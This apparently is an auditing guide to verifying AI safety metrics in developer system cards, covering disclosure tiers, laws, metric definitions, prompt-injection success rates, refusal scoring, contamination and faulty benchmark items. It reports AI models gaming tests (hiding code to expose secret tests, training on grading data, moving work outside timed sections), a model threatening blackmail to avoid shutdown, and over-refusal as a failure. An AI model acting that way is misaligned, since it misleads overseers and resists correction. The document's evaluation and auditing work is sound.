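SecureBio, the group behind the Virology Capabilities Test, helped write AEF-1 and has published an account of how it follows the standard. SecureBio asks for model snapshots as close as possible to the product the developer will release, and for versions without safety filters or safety training, so that it can measure what the model could do if the safeguards failed. Its public reports state which configurations it had and whether the access was too limited to judge anything important.

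SecureBio accepts money from companies for some assessments and discloses which ones. Developers see its reports before publication and can point out confidential business information for redaction, but they can't remove a result for looking bad. When SecureBio withholds something, it states whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

SecureBio goes beyond AEF-1 in a few ways. It keeps some questions entirely private and regularly compares models' scores on those with their scores on the rest, because a large gap may mean the other questions have leaked. It gives developers only summary statistics, which makes it harder to train a model to pass particular questions. It also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's when it considers disclosure appropriate, and issues corrections if it finds a mistake.

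When SecureBio runs private tests for developers, it doesn't give them the answers or other scoring information. This protects the tests, but it means that an auditor who wants to check one of these scores in a system card needs an agreement with SecureBio as well as one with the developer.

All of this comes from SecureBio's description of its own work. An auditor who plans to rely on one of its results should ask for the contract and the list of redactions, as they would with a developer.

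### Why developers withhold details

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information about biological tests into three tiers.

The first is for the public and includes the research question, the general method, the models tested, the main findings, the limitations and one sample question from a benchmark, with anything hazardous blacked out. If people took part, the report should also give their scores.

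The Forum's second tier is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers. It includes full descriptions of how an attack might unfold, detailed methods and interpretation, and the techniques testers used to get the best performance out of the model.

Only those directly responsible for managing the risk should see the third tier, which covers training data, private test sets and specific weaknesses in a model. A developer might share a weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

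The Forum gives two main reasons for secrecy. Some details would directly help someone trying to cause harm, and others would draw attention to a danger that few people had considered. Developers also want to protect trade secrets. According to UK AISI's summary, Canada also advises evaluators that publishing test material can contaminate later tests.

These tiers partly explain the disclosure scores that Reed and colleagues gave to three developers in 2025. STREAM requires developers to explain in public how testers drew out the model's best performance, while the Forum puts most of that detail in the second tier, though it acknowledges that many experts disagree. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for the missing sample questions, because the Forum puts those in the first tier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all members of the Forum.

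The Forum also allows the tier to depend on the result. If a test shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer may keep most details private and publish only a general level of risk. Some experts want more openness than usual when the developer claims that a model can't do something. Both positions are reasonable, but together they may skew published biological results towards reassuring ones. An auditor should ask for a list of every test the developer ran, even if the results stay secret.

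### Confirming a result that the public may not see

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) itself describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm developers' evaluations and safety claims. Other industries have long had ways to show outsiders sensitive material. Auditors can work on company premises, use monitored devices, or let only part of the team see the most dangerous files. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has tested software with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that lets each side run an evaluation without exposing its secrets to the other. The tests so far have involved only small systems that aren't in commercial use.

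Anthropic's private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, which it used to test Claude 4, would suit an on-site check. The auditor would start with written terms that specify the score, the model snapshot and the records for every run of the test, including runs that Anthropic left out of its report. The terms would also let the auditor say publicly if Anthropic refused a request.

The auditor would read all 33 questions on site with a biosecurity specialist, regrade the answers and recompute the score. Checking only a sample would save little time and could easily mislead. If three of the 33 grades were wrong, a random sample of ten would miss all three about 32% of the time. The specialist could also judge whether the questions required more than factual recall. If Anthropic still had the snapshot, the auditor could rerun the test on it.

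The auditor might then publish only a few sentences, confirming or correcting the score, describing the access, and saying whether anything kept secret would change a reader's view of the score. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for whole audits, in which the company's board gets the full report and the public gets a summary, along with the auditor's confirmation that the summary is fair. Readers still have to trust the auditor, so the auditor's independence matters most in these cases.

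### What the law requires

Brundage and colleagues wrote in January that existing regulations generally require companies only to have some kind of safety and security policy. A company can follow its policy and still publish an inaccurate safety metric, so an auditor needs to know whether a law covers the metric too.

California's SB 53 comes close. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside evaluators. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a model, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Publishing a false score on a bioweapons test could therefore break the law. The browser figures probably fall outside the ban, because the law defines a catastrophe as, roughly, a single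 incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 doesn't require an audit, but it does require developers to keep evidence that an auditor could use. A developer that redacts a required document must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why, and must keep the unredacted version for five years.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also centers on a published safety policy. The version the legislature passed in 2025 banned knowingly false or materially misleading statements in the documents it required, which would include any metrics in them. The state has since amended the act, so an auditor should check the final wording. In Brundage and colleagues' comparison, neither state's law covers harms such as emotional dependence on AI and self-harm, so Mythos 5's 54% score in long conversations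 about suicide and self-harm probably falls outside both laws.

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including test results, and to give it to regulators on request. A company can be fined for giving regulators incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response. This penalty covers inaccurate metrics in the documentation regulators receive, which may differ from the public model card. An auditor with access to both should compare them.

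The EU's code of practice for these models also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, without defining the term. In June, the European Commission was still asking experts how independent and qualified those evaluators should be (*Qualification requirements for external evaluators of GPAI models with systemic risk*, 2026). Under a different law, the EU already requires annual independent audits of very large online platforms (NTIA, *Ecosystem Requirements*).

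Other state measures deal with auditors more directly. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify that developers were managing risks properly, but it did not focus on the accuracy of published scores. California's AB 1405 would create a registry of AI auditors but not specify which numbers they check. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Whether these audits catch wrong metrics will depend on their criteria. If auditors only check that a company followed its own policy, they have no reason to recalculate a score unless the policy promises accurate reporting.

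The voluntary commitments of September 2026 concern embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, and outside auditors. An auditor can judge how far each company has carried them out by asking it for the signed access terms, the evaluators' names and any reports the evaluators published without the company's edits. Embedded evaluators could have better access to staff, code and logs than anyone else. But they would depend on the company every day for that access, so the auditor should find out who pays them and who can remove them.

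## Checking how each metric is defined

After obtaining the records, the auditor works out exactly what each metric counts. Two teams can start from the same transcripts, make no arithmetic errors and still publish different rates because one dropped crashed runs or counted half-finished tasks as successes. Most readers see only a label such as "attack success rate" and guess what it counts.

### Writing the metric as a formula

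A metric definition has five parts. The numerator is what the testers counted, and the denominator is all the cases in which it could have happened. The unit is what counts as one case, such as an attempt, a conversation or a task. The conditions include the model snapshot, safeguards, harness and settings. The fifth part is the rule for combining the cases into one figure. The auditor first tries to identify all five from the published report alone, because that is all most readers will have.

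For the browser test in Anthropic's June card for Mythos 5, the result looks like this.

| Part | From the card | What the auditor still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator | Attacks that a program in the test environment marked as successful | Does an attack count if the agent starts to obey and then stops? |
| Denominator | All attempts (caption), or injections the model viewed (text) | Which one? Do crashed runs count? |
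| Unit | One attempt, or one scenario for the figures in brackets | Do all ten attempts in a scenario use the same attack? |
| Conditions | Extended thinking on, with one of three sets of safeguards | Which version of the "updated" safeguards did Anthropic test? |
| Combining rule | Apparently all attempts pooled | Does a scenario with fewer valid attempts count for less? |

The choice of denominator can greatly change the reported rate. Suppose an agent sees the hidden instruction in 1,000 of 1,290 attempts and obeys it in 300. The attack success rate is 30% if only the attempts where the agent saw the instruction are counted, but 23% if all attempts are. An agent that gave up before opening the hostile page would look safer on the second measure, even though it hadn't resisted an attack.

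Scores published under one product name can come from different test conditions. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the model scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 when working alone and 91.9 in an "ultra mode" that hands parts of the work to subagents. A customer who uses the ordinary mode should expect something closer to the lower score.

The auditor then compares the formula with the code, if the developer provides it, because the code often handles cases that the written definition leaves out. For example, if a run crashes before the agent reaches the hostile page, the code may record a failed attack, which lowers the attack success rate. Next, the auditor compares the definition with the one in the previous model card, since a developer can keep a metric's name while changing what it counts. If the definition has changed, the developer should recompute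 one of the two figures using the other's definition or stop presenting them as a trend.

The auditor sends the developer written questions about anything that is still unclear. If the records allow, the auditor also calculates the metric under each possible reading of its definition. A footnote is enough if the readings give 29.7% and 29.9%, but if they change which model ranks first, the developer should state next to the number which reading it used.

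### Attack success over many attempts

Attackers rarely stop after one try. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 2% per attempt, the chance over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, so a report could give either figure for the same safeguard, depending on whether it measures success per attempt or over 100 attempts.

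Real attempts aren't independent, though. Some scenarios are much easier to breach than others, and an attack that fails on a page once will often fail there again. In an extreme case, attacks always work in two of every hundred scenarios and never in the rest. The rate per attempt is still 2%, but after a hundred tries at each scenario, the attacker has breached only 2% of them.

The browser test shows how large this effect can be. Without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 29.7% of attempts, with ten attempts per scenario. If those attempts had been independent and all scenarios equally hard, about 125 of the 129 scenarios would have been breached at least once, but 71 were. With the safeguards in use in June, the same assumptions give 63 breached scenarios, and Anthropic found 25.

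If an attacker learns from each failure, later attempts are more likely to work than earlier ones, and the formula can instead underestimate the danger. An auditor should therefore treat the 87% as an illustration, ask for the measured share of scenarios breached within a stated number of attempts, and ask whether the attacker could adapt between attempts.

The same check helps with the Gray Swan result in the June card, where an attacker had a 4.8% chance of success within a hundred tries. The success rate per try is therefore between about 0.05% and 4.8%, depending on how much the successes cluster in a few scenarios. The browser test's 29.7% is a rate per try, so it is at least six times the Gray Swan rate per try. The two tests used different attacks, so this gap doesn't prove that either number is wrong, but 4.8% and 29.7% aren't directly comparable because one covers a hundred tries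 and the other covers a single try.

### Refusals of harmful and harmless requests

A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. A high rate is good if the requests are harmful and bad if they are harmless, so a single rate over a mixture of both means very little. Reporting the share of "correct" responses, meaning harmful requests refused and harmless ones answered, doesn't solve the problem, because that share also depends on the mixture. Suppose model A refuses everything, while model B refuses 90% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. If half the test requests are harmful, A scores 50% and B scores 94%, but if 95% are harmful, A scores 95% and B scores about 90%.

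| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 100% | 90% |
| Harmless requests refused | 100% | 2% |
| Correct responses, test set half harmful | 50% | 94% |
| Correct responses, test set 95% harmful | 95% | 90.4% |

Model A is useless, but it gets the better score if the test set contains few harmless requests. The auditor should ask for separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, with the number of requests behind each. The harmless requests should also be similar enough to harmful ones that a model might wrongly refuse them. Hardly any model refuses to explain how to bake bread, so a better test is to ask how to protect a network from an attack that the model would refuse to carry out.

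Refusing isn't always the safe response, even to sensitive requests. Anthropic's November 2026 guidance, *Building strong safety evaluations*, covers how to design, run and report tests of whether a model does the right thing. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes its position on users in crisis: "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". A model that refused every question about suicide would get a perfect refusal rate but leave people without support.

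The auditor also has to find out what counts as a refusal. When Opus 4.8 takes over a flagged request from Fable 5, a tester could count it as a refusal by Fable 5, count it as an answer from the product, or exclude it. Unless the tester reports which method they used, readers can't compare the two refusal rates for such a product with those for a model that handles every request itself.

### Passing once, passing every time and finishing the task

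Testers often run the same task several times. They can count it as passed if the model succeeds at least once, or only if it succeeds every time. A model that succeeds in 80% of independent runs has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs, but only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five.

The right rule for scoring repeated attempts depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model can't help build a weapon, one success in five attempts is worrying, because a determined user can keep trying and use the best answer, though a novice may not be able to recognize it. If the claim is that an agent reliably asks permission before deleting files, asking only one time in five is a terrible result. The auditor should be suspicious when a developer uses the lenient rule for good behavior and the strict rule for dangerous abilities, since both choices make the model look safer.

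The same choice comes up within a task. OSWorld 2.0 is a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, and an auditor who finds a score for it in a system card needs to know whether the score counts only finished tasks or includes partial credit. If a benchmark had ten tasks of ten steps each, an agent that completed nine steps of every task would score 90% with partial credit and 0% without it. An agent that finished five tasks and didn't start the others would score 50% either way, so the scoring rule would determine which agent ranked higher.

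For a customer who wants an expense report filed, the better measure counts only fully completed tasks. For a dangerous task, a high partial-credit score can be an early warning, because a person might supply the missing step. But partial credit counts easy steps as much as hard ones unless the testers weight them, so an agent could score 90% by doing everything except the one step that makes an attack work. The auditor should ask for both scores and for the steps that agents most often fail.

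### Three time horizons for one model

A scoring rule affected the result even more in METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures across tasks of different lengths and finds the point where the curve crosses 50%.

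METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same kind of harness. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted source code that showed the expected answer.

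Buntz reports what happened under each way of scoring those runs.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | About 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure gives the model no credit for tasks it might have solved honestly, while counting it as success treats finding the answer key as skill at the task. Leaving the runs out removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which determine where a high time horizon falls. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. All three figures also depend on METR detecting the cheating.

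According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take a person 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore ranks below it under METR's usual rule, at 11.3 hours, and possibly far above it under the other two. A dashboard that showed only the 11.3 hours would mislead readers, even though it would follow METR's usual practice.

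METR did conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work and couldn't fully automate AI research. Besides the time horizon, it drew on the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire, both of which OpenAI had provided. An auditor citing METR's post should mention that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it before publication.

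Sometimes testers can fix the leak and run the task again. In a revised card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported finding 11 unintended solutions on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. It blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The model still got eight right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Reruns are harder when the model invents its own exploits. METR also believes the prompts in its harness affect how often a model cheats, so a rerun with a sterner prompt would test something slightly different.

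The auditor should ask how many runs had detected cheating, how those runs were scored and what the result would be under other scoring rules. Such requests will probably become more common. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

### Whether the metric measures what its label claims

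A metric with a complete formula can still measure the wrong thing, which means it lacks construct validity. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives two questions that biologists ask when reading each other's papers: what did the researchers actually measure, and what claims does that support?

Some safety metrics rely on people's opinions of how much a model helped. In one exercise, expert teams used Claude Mythos 5.2, a successor to Mythos 5.1, on biology problems. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the results from Anthropic's card. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model, they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours allowed. Comparing the teams with a group that did the same task without the model would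 measure the difference directly. The number of days saved also doesn't measure how good the plans were, and no team's report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Most AI benchmarks have weaknesses of this kind. *Measuring what matters* (Bean et al., 2025) used 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. Around half had a vague or disputed definition of what they measured, often because it was an abstract quality such as reasoning or harmlessness. Only 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models.

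Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders define the phenomenon they want to measure, measure only that, choose test items that represent it, and acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse. Builders should also prepare for test questions leaking into training data, compare models statistically, analyze the errors models make, and explain why the benchmark is a valid measure. The review covers published academic benchmarks, so its percentages don't apply to developers' private safety tests. An auditor can still ask developers for the same things, including a definition of "harmless", without which they have little basis for reporting a harmlessness score.

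One way to test construct validity is to start with the harm and work towards the test. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that testers design evaluations of dangerous capabilities in this way. The auditor writes down the steps an attacker would have to take, asks a specialist to match the test items to them, and looks for steps that no item covers. For example, a test meant to measure help with cyberattacks measures only knowledge of terminology if that is all its questions ask about.

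Another check is to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answer options, and see whether the score changes. If it does, the test is partly measuring the format. For example, o3 beat o1 on the virology test in SecureBio's recommended format but not in the one OpenAI used.

Tests of how models tend to behave also need a control condition. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 UK AI Security Institute report on tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers don't want. The institute found that many of these tests lacked hypotheses and control conditions and relied on anecdotes. Transformer's example is an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. The researchers had closed off the model's other options until it did something like this.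 Aengus Lynch, who led the study, defended it as a demonstration of what the risks look like. The experiment can fairly be used that way, but a report shouldn't present its results as the rate at which models blackmail people.

The most direct check is to compare test results with behavior in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often engage in "metagaming", roughly reasoning about the test itself. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in similar test cases, which surprised OpenAI, since one might expect models to behave better when they detect a test. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking models, but its failure rate wasn't a good estimate of how often they would ignore a warning in real use.

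Auditors often can't make this comparison, because developers hold the records of real use and rare failures may not have happened yet. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, says it is "very difficult" to ensure that results are informative outside the tested settings. If no comparison exists, the auditor should limit the metric's label to the tested setting. For example, a developer can defend the label "Ignored warnings in 4% of simulated coding tasks", though it is less impressive than "4% misalignment rate".

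### Anthropic's guidance and its own cards

Anthropic's November guidance covers many of the same problems. It defines a safety evaluation as a test of how readily a model causes or contributes to harm, rather than what the model can do, so it is more useful for checking metrics on refusals and self-harm conversations than metrics on time horizons or bioweapons knowledge.

Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* summarizes much of the advice. Developers should first write down a clear question about the behavior and decide whether to observe it or test whether a particular change caused it. Technical staff should work with specialists in the relevant harm, such as psychologists or biologists. The guidance also recommends using fresh and varied test questions, restricting test environments and monitoring them live, and measuring harmful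 compliance and unnecessary refusals separately.

Anthropic recommends testing whole conversations, because people often get harmful information out of a model gradually. In its example, a user presents a romance scam as an effort to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. A second AI model plays the user and reacts to each answer. The model under test fails if any response is inappropriate.

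It is sensible to pass a conversation only if every response in it is appropriate, but the score then depends heavily on whether the metric counts responses or conversations. If each response is appropriate 95% of the time and the responses are independent, a model passes only 60% of ten-response conversations. In the June card, Mythos 5 responded appropriately in 54% of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. If Anthropic used this rule and each conversation had ten independent responses, 54% would correspond to about 94% of individual responses. The auditor would need the actual rule and conversation lengths before comparing the 54% with any score for single questions.

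Ryan reports that Anthropic wants developers to start by defining what they want to measure before testing, checking AI graders against human judgment, and reporting uncertainty. The company's own card for Mythos 5.2 doesn't fully meet the first recommendation. Anthropic reported there that 43% of transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behavior scored 6 or higher for evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognized that it was being tested. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card's wording leaves it unclear how common this awareness is.

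An AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and an AI judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more requires a link between the model's awareness of the test and a concrete choice it made, so the 43% is the share of transcripts in which awareness seems to have affected a choice. The share in which the model recognized a test could be much higher, but readers can't calculate it because scores from 2 to 5 cover both weak evidence of awareness and awareness with no link to the model's actions.

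cheema's other complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior, in either direction or size. OpenAI's finding about warnings is a reason not to assume that a model behaves better when it spots a test. An auditor could ask Anthropic to rename the metric "test awareness that affected a choice", publish the share of transcripts at each score, and state how often the affected choice was safer or less safe than the model's usual behavior.

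## Checking the data behind a metric

A metric with a sound definition can still be wrong if the records behind it are faulty. The browser test in Anthropic's June card for Mythos 5 apparently consists of 1,290 attempts, and each one needs a working test page, the right settings, a complete transcript and a correct grade. The auditor has to find out how many attempts lack at least one of these, and whether correcting the faulty records would change a reader's conclusion.

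### Tracing records in both directions

The recorded items that feed a metric are its data elements. A safety test usually has five kinds.

| Data element | Typical fault | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Test items and answer keys | A wrong key, or a test that rejects correct answers | The question files, with the date of each change |
| Run settings | A time, tool or memory limit other than the one reported | The configuration saved with each run |
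| Transcripts | Lost, duplicated or cut-off runs | The harness's raw logs |
| Grades | A violation marked harmless, or the reverse | The grader's output and any later changes to it |
| Exclusions | Runs dropped because of how they turned out | The list of dropped runs, with reasons |

The method for checking the data behind a metric comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Under GAO's *Assessing Data Reliability* (2019), data are reliable if they suit the audit's purpose and are complete and accurate enough for it. GAO's auditors can check a sample of records against the source documents, or start with a sample of source documents and check them against the records.

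Tracing a published figure back to its data catches invented and incorrect entries. To check the browser test's 29.7%, the auditor would ask for the list of attempts behind it, draw some at random and open the transcript of each. This would reveal any success in the sample that had no transcript and any run on the wrong snapshot. Sometimes the auditor must first work out which test a score came from. *Evaluation Cards*, for example, traced a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" to the accuracy figure for MATH-500, one benchmark within a larger collection.

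Tracing forward from the records catches omissions. The auditor picks some runs from records created before anyone calculated a score, such as the harness's logs or the bill for computing time, and looks for those runs in the final results. Checking every row of the results file would not reveal a run that someone had left out. In one audit of higher-education data, GAO traced 40 random records back to their source documents. It also compared the list of school closures with news reports to look for gaps. Auditors of AI metrics can use outside evidence in the same way, for example by asking external testers which problems they reported to the developer.

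Counting the records is an easy first check. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported running each of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks five times, so an auditor should find 445 transcripts. The same card lists SWE-bench Multilingual, a coding benchmark, as having 300 problems in one place and 297 in another. Three missing problems could move the score of 87.3% by only about a point, but the auditor should still ask why they are missing, because the same cause may have removed more problems from other tests.

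GAO also recommends looking for duplicates, missing values and impossible dates, and asking whether the system keeps a history of changes or overwrites old entries. The history matters most for grades, because the final file would look normal even if someone had changed a grade after seeing the overall score.

GAO accepts data with errors, as long as a reasonable person who knew about the errors wouldn't doubt the finding. Its auditors can conclude that the data are reliable enough for the purpose, that they aren't, or that there is no way to tell, for instance because someone deleted the original files. If a developer kept the grades but not the transcripts, auditors should reach the third conclusion, since nobody can check the grades any more.

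### Faulty test items

The auditor can examine the test items before looking at any run. Three large benchmark audits in 2026 found far more faults than the benchmarks' users had expected. The benchmarks measure coding or mathematics rather than safety, although OpenAI also uses progress in coding to track dangerous capabilities.

| Benchmark | What the detailed review covered | Faulty items | Share of the whole benchmark |
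|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems, which a strong model often failed | 82 | At least 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro (public part) | 286 of 731 tasks, which an automated filter had flagged | 200 or 249, depending on the reviewers | At least 27.4% or 34.1% |
| FrontierMath | The full set of 350 problems | 147 | 42% |

SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs from open-source software. A model gets the surrounding code and a description of the bug, and its fix has to pass tests that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

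Most of these faults caused the tests to reject correct work. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a working fix that used a different name would fail. Other tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because a strong model often failed them. Unfair tests are one reason models fail, so the sample was bound to contain many of them. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the other 362. Those probably have fewer unfair tests, because o3 usually passed them, but they could include tests that accept incorrect fixes, which an audit of problems the model often failed would tend to miss.

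In the same post, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. By July it had audited that benchmark too, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher judged 200 of them broken. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

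Unlike the 59.4%, this estimate is a share of the whole public benchmark, but it assumes that the filter missed no faulty tasks among the other 445. An auditor could test this by having engineers review a random sample of those tasks. Some faults raise scores instead of lowering them. For example, "low-coverage tests" let incomplete fixes pass. Engineers most often chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents' figure was 4.1%.

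FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. In May, Epoch AI posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch promised a human review, which led to the corrected set described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, for a total of 147, or 42% of the original 350.

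Epoch's first estimate had been far lower. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced the benchmark in *FrontierMath* and reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Random sampling was the right method, but it couldn't account for errors that the second reviewers missed. The two figures may also count different things, because the 42% can include small errors as well as fatal ones.

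For a safety test, the auditor should ask a specialist to answer a random sample of items without seeing the key, then compare the specialist's answers with it. It also makes sense to examine the items that most models get wrong, because faults are easiest to find there, but the auditor should report the rate of faulty items in that group separately. If enough items are faulty to matter, the developer should remove or correct them and rescore every model in the comparison.

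### Contamination

Contamination (test questions or answers in the training data) usually raises the score on a test of dangerous knowledge, making the model look more dangerous than it is. On a refusal test, it can make the model look safer than it is, because the model may have learned to refuse those particular requests and not others like them.

The most direct check is to search the training data, which normally only the developer can do. Anthropic did this for CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, and found most of the questions and answers there. It then rewrote 100 items so that the correct answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. Mythos Preview and two rival models all scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals, so Anthropic concluded that memorization had contributed little. But if the rewritten items were slightly easier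 than the originals, the higher scores could hide some memorization.

An auditor without access to the training data can try to get the model to repeat test material from memory. For each problem in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the official fix or exact wording from the description for some problems. This shows that the models had been trained on those problems, but not how much this raised their scores.

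To estimate the effect on scores, Anthropic had an AI model compare each solution with the official one and judge how likely it was to have been memorized. Anthropic then removed the suspicious problems and recalculated the scores. At Anthropic's reference setting, this removed 8–15% of the problems from each of three SWE-bench versions, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. Anthropic concluded that memorization did not explain the improvement.

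Mythos Preview's 93.9% score on SWE-bench Verified is still hard to reconcile with the February audit. OpenAI considered the 82 faulty problems extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly. Mythos Preview failed only about 30 of the 500 problems, so it passed more than 50 of those 82 even if all its failures were among them. It may have inferred the hidden requirements from the surrounding code or memorized them. Anthropic's filter tests whether the model's lead over older models survives, not whether 93.9% is a fair measure of its skill. An auditor could resolve much of this uncertainty by reading the transcripts for those 82 problems.

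The card is also inconsistent about SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic describes the benchmark as having "no public ground-truth leakage", but reports signs of memorization in all three SWE-bench versions it checked, including Pro. OpenAI also found some contamination in Pro, though it was rarer and less severe than in Verified.

Some tests let the model search the web, where it can find leaked answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the questions and had Claude Opus 4.6 review every transcript. If the model had found an answer on such a site, Anthropic regraded the response as wrong. To estimate memorization on BrowseComp, Anthropic tested Mythos Preview without tools or extended thinking. The model answered 24.0% of the questions, but some of those answers came from long chains of reasoning. Counting only short responses gave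 15.1%, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorization.

### Faults in runs and missing runs

A test can run under the wrong conditions even when its question files are correct. While testing Mythos Preview on AI research tasks, Anthropic found a bug in its test software that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of context (the text a model can take into account at once), even if they could handle a million. Anthropic reran the tests for Opus 4.6 and put the new scores in the card. It reported that the changes did not affect its earlier conclusions about risk.

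A limit like this can make a model look weaker than it is, which is dangerous when the test is meant to rule out a harmful ability. It can also make the next model's progress look larger than it was. The auditor should ask which other tests used the same default and compare the old scores with the new ones.

Time limits can have a similar effect. Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under the standard limits. With up to four hours per task and the latest corrections to the tasks, it scored 92.1%. Anthropic made both changes at once, so the card's readers can't tell how much of the ten-point gain came from the extra time.

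To catch such faults, the auditor checks the settings saved with each run against those in the report, but reports often list too few settings for this. In the *Evaluation Cards* data, 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result, such as the prompt format or the maximum answer length.

Next, the auditor looks at the runs the developer left out. Mythos Preview found two ways to exploit the scoring that Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. In a task that measured how much the model could speed up AI training code, it moved work outside the timed section. In a forecasting task, it found the grading data and trained on it. Anthropic's software checked every transcript for cheating, refusals and technical faults, and people checked every top-scoring trial. The company excluded trials with problems from the final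 scores.

Checking only the top trials is enough if the published figure is the best score. But for the training-code task, Anthropic published an average speedup of 51.91 times. A trial with a middling score could have involved a partial exploit that the software missed, and it would still count towards that average. This figure matters little, because recent models had already passed almost all of the thresholds and Anthropic didn't use these results for its main decision on automated research. If a figure checked this way did support a release decision, an auditor should ask for a human check of ordinary trials too.

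The auditor should ask for the number of excluded runs for each model, broken down by reason, because the reason affects whether an exclusion raises or lowers the score. Leaving out a run in which the model cheated usually lowers a capability score, while leaving out a refusal usually raises it. (The developer should already have defined how to score cheating.) The auditor also needs to know whether the developer wrote the exclusion rule before seeing the scores, and whether it applied the same rule to the older models in the table.

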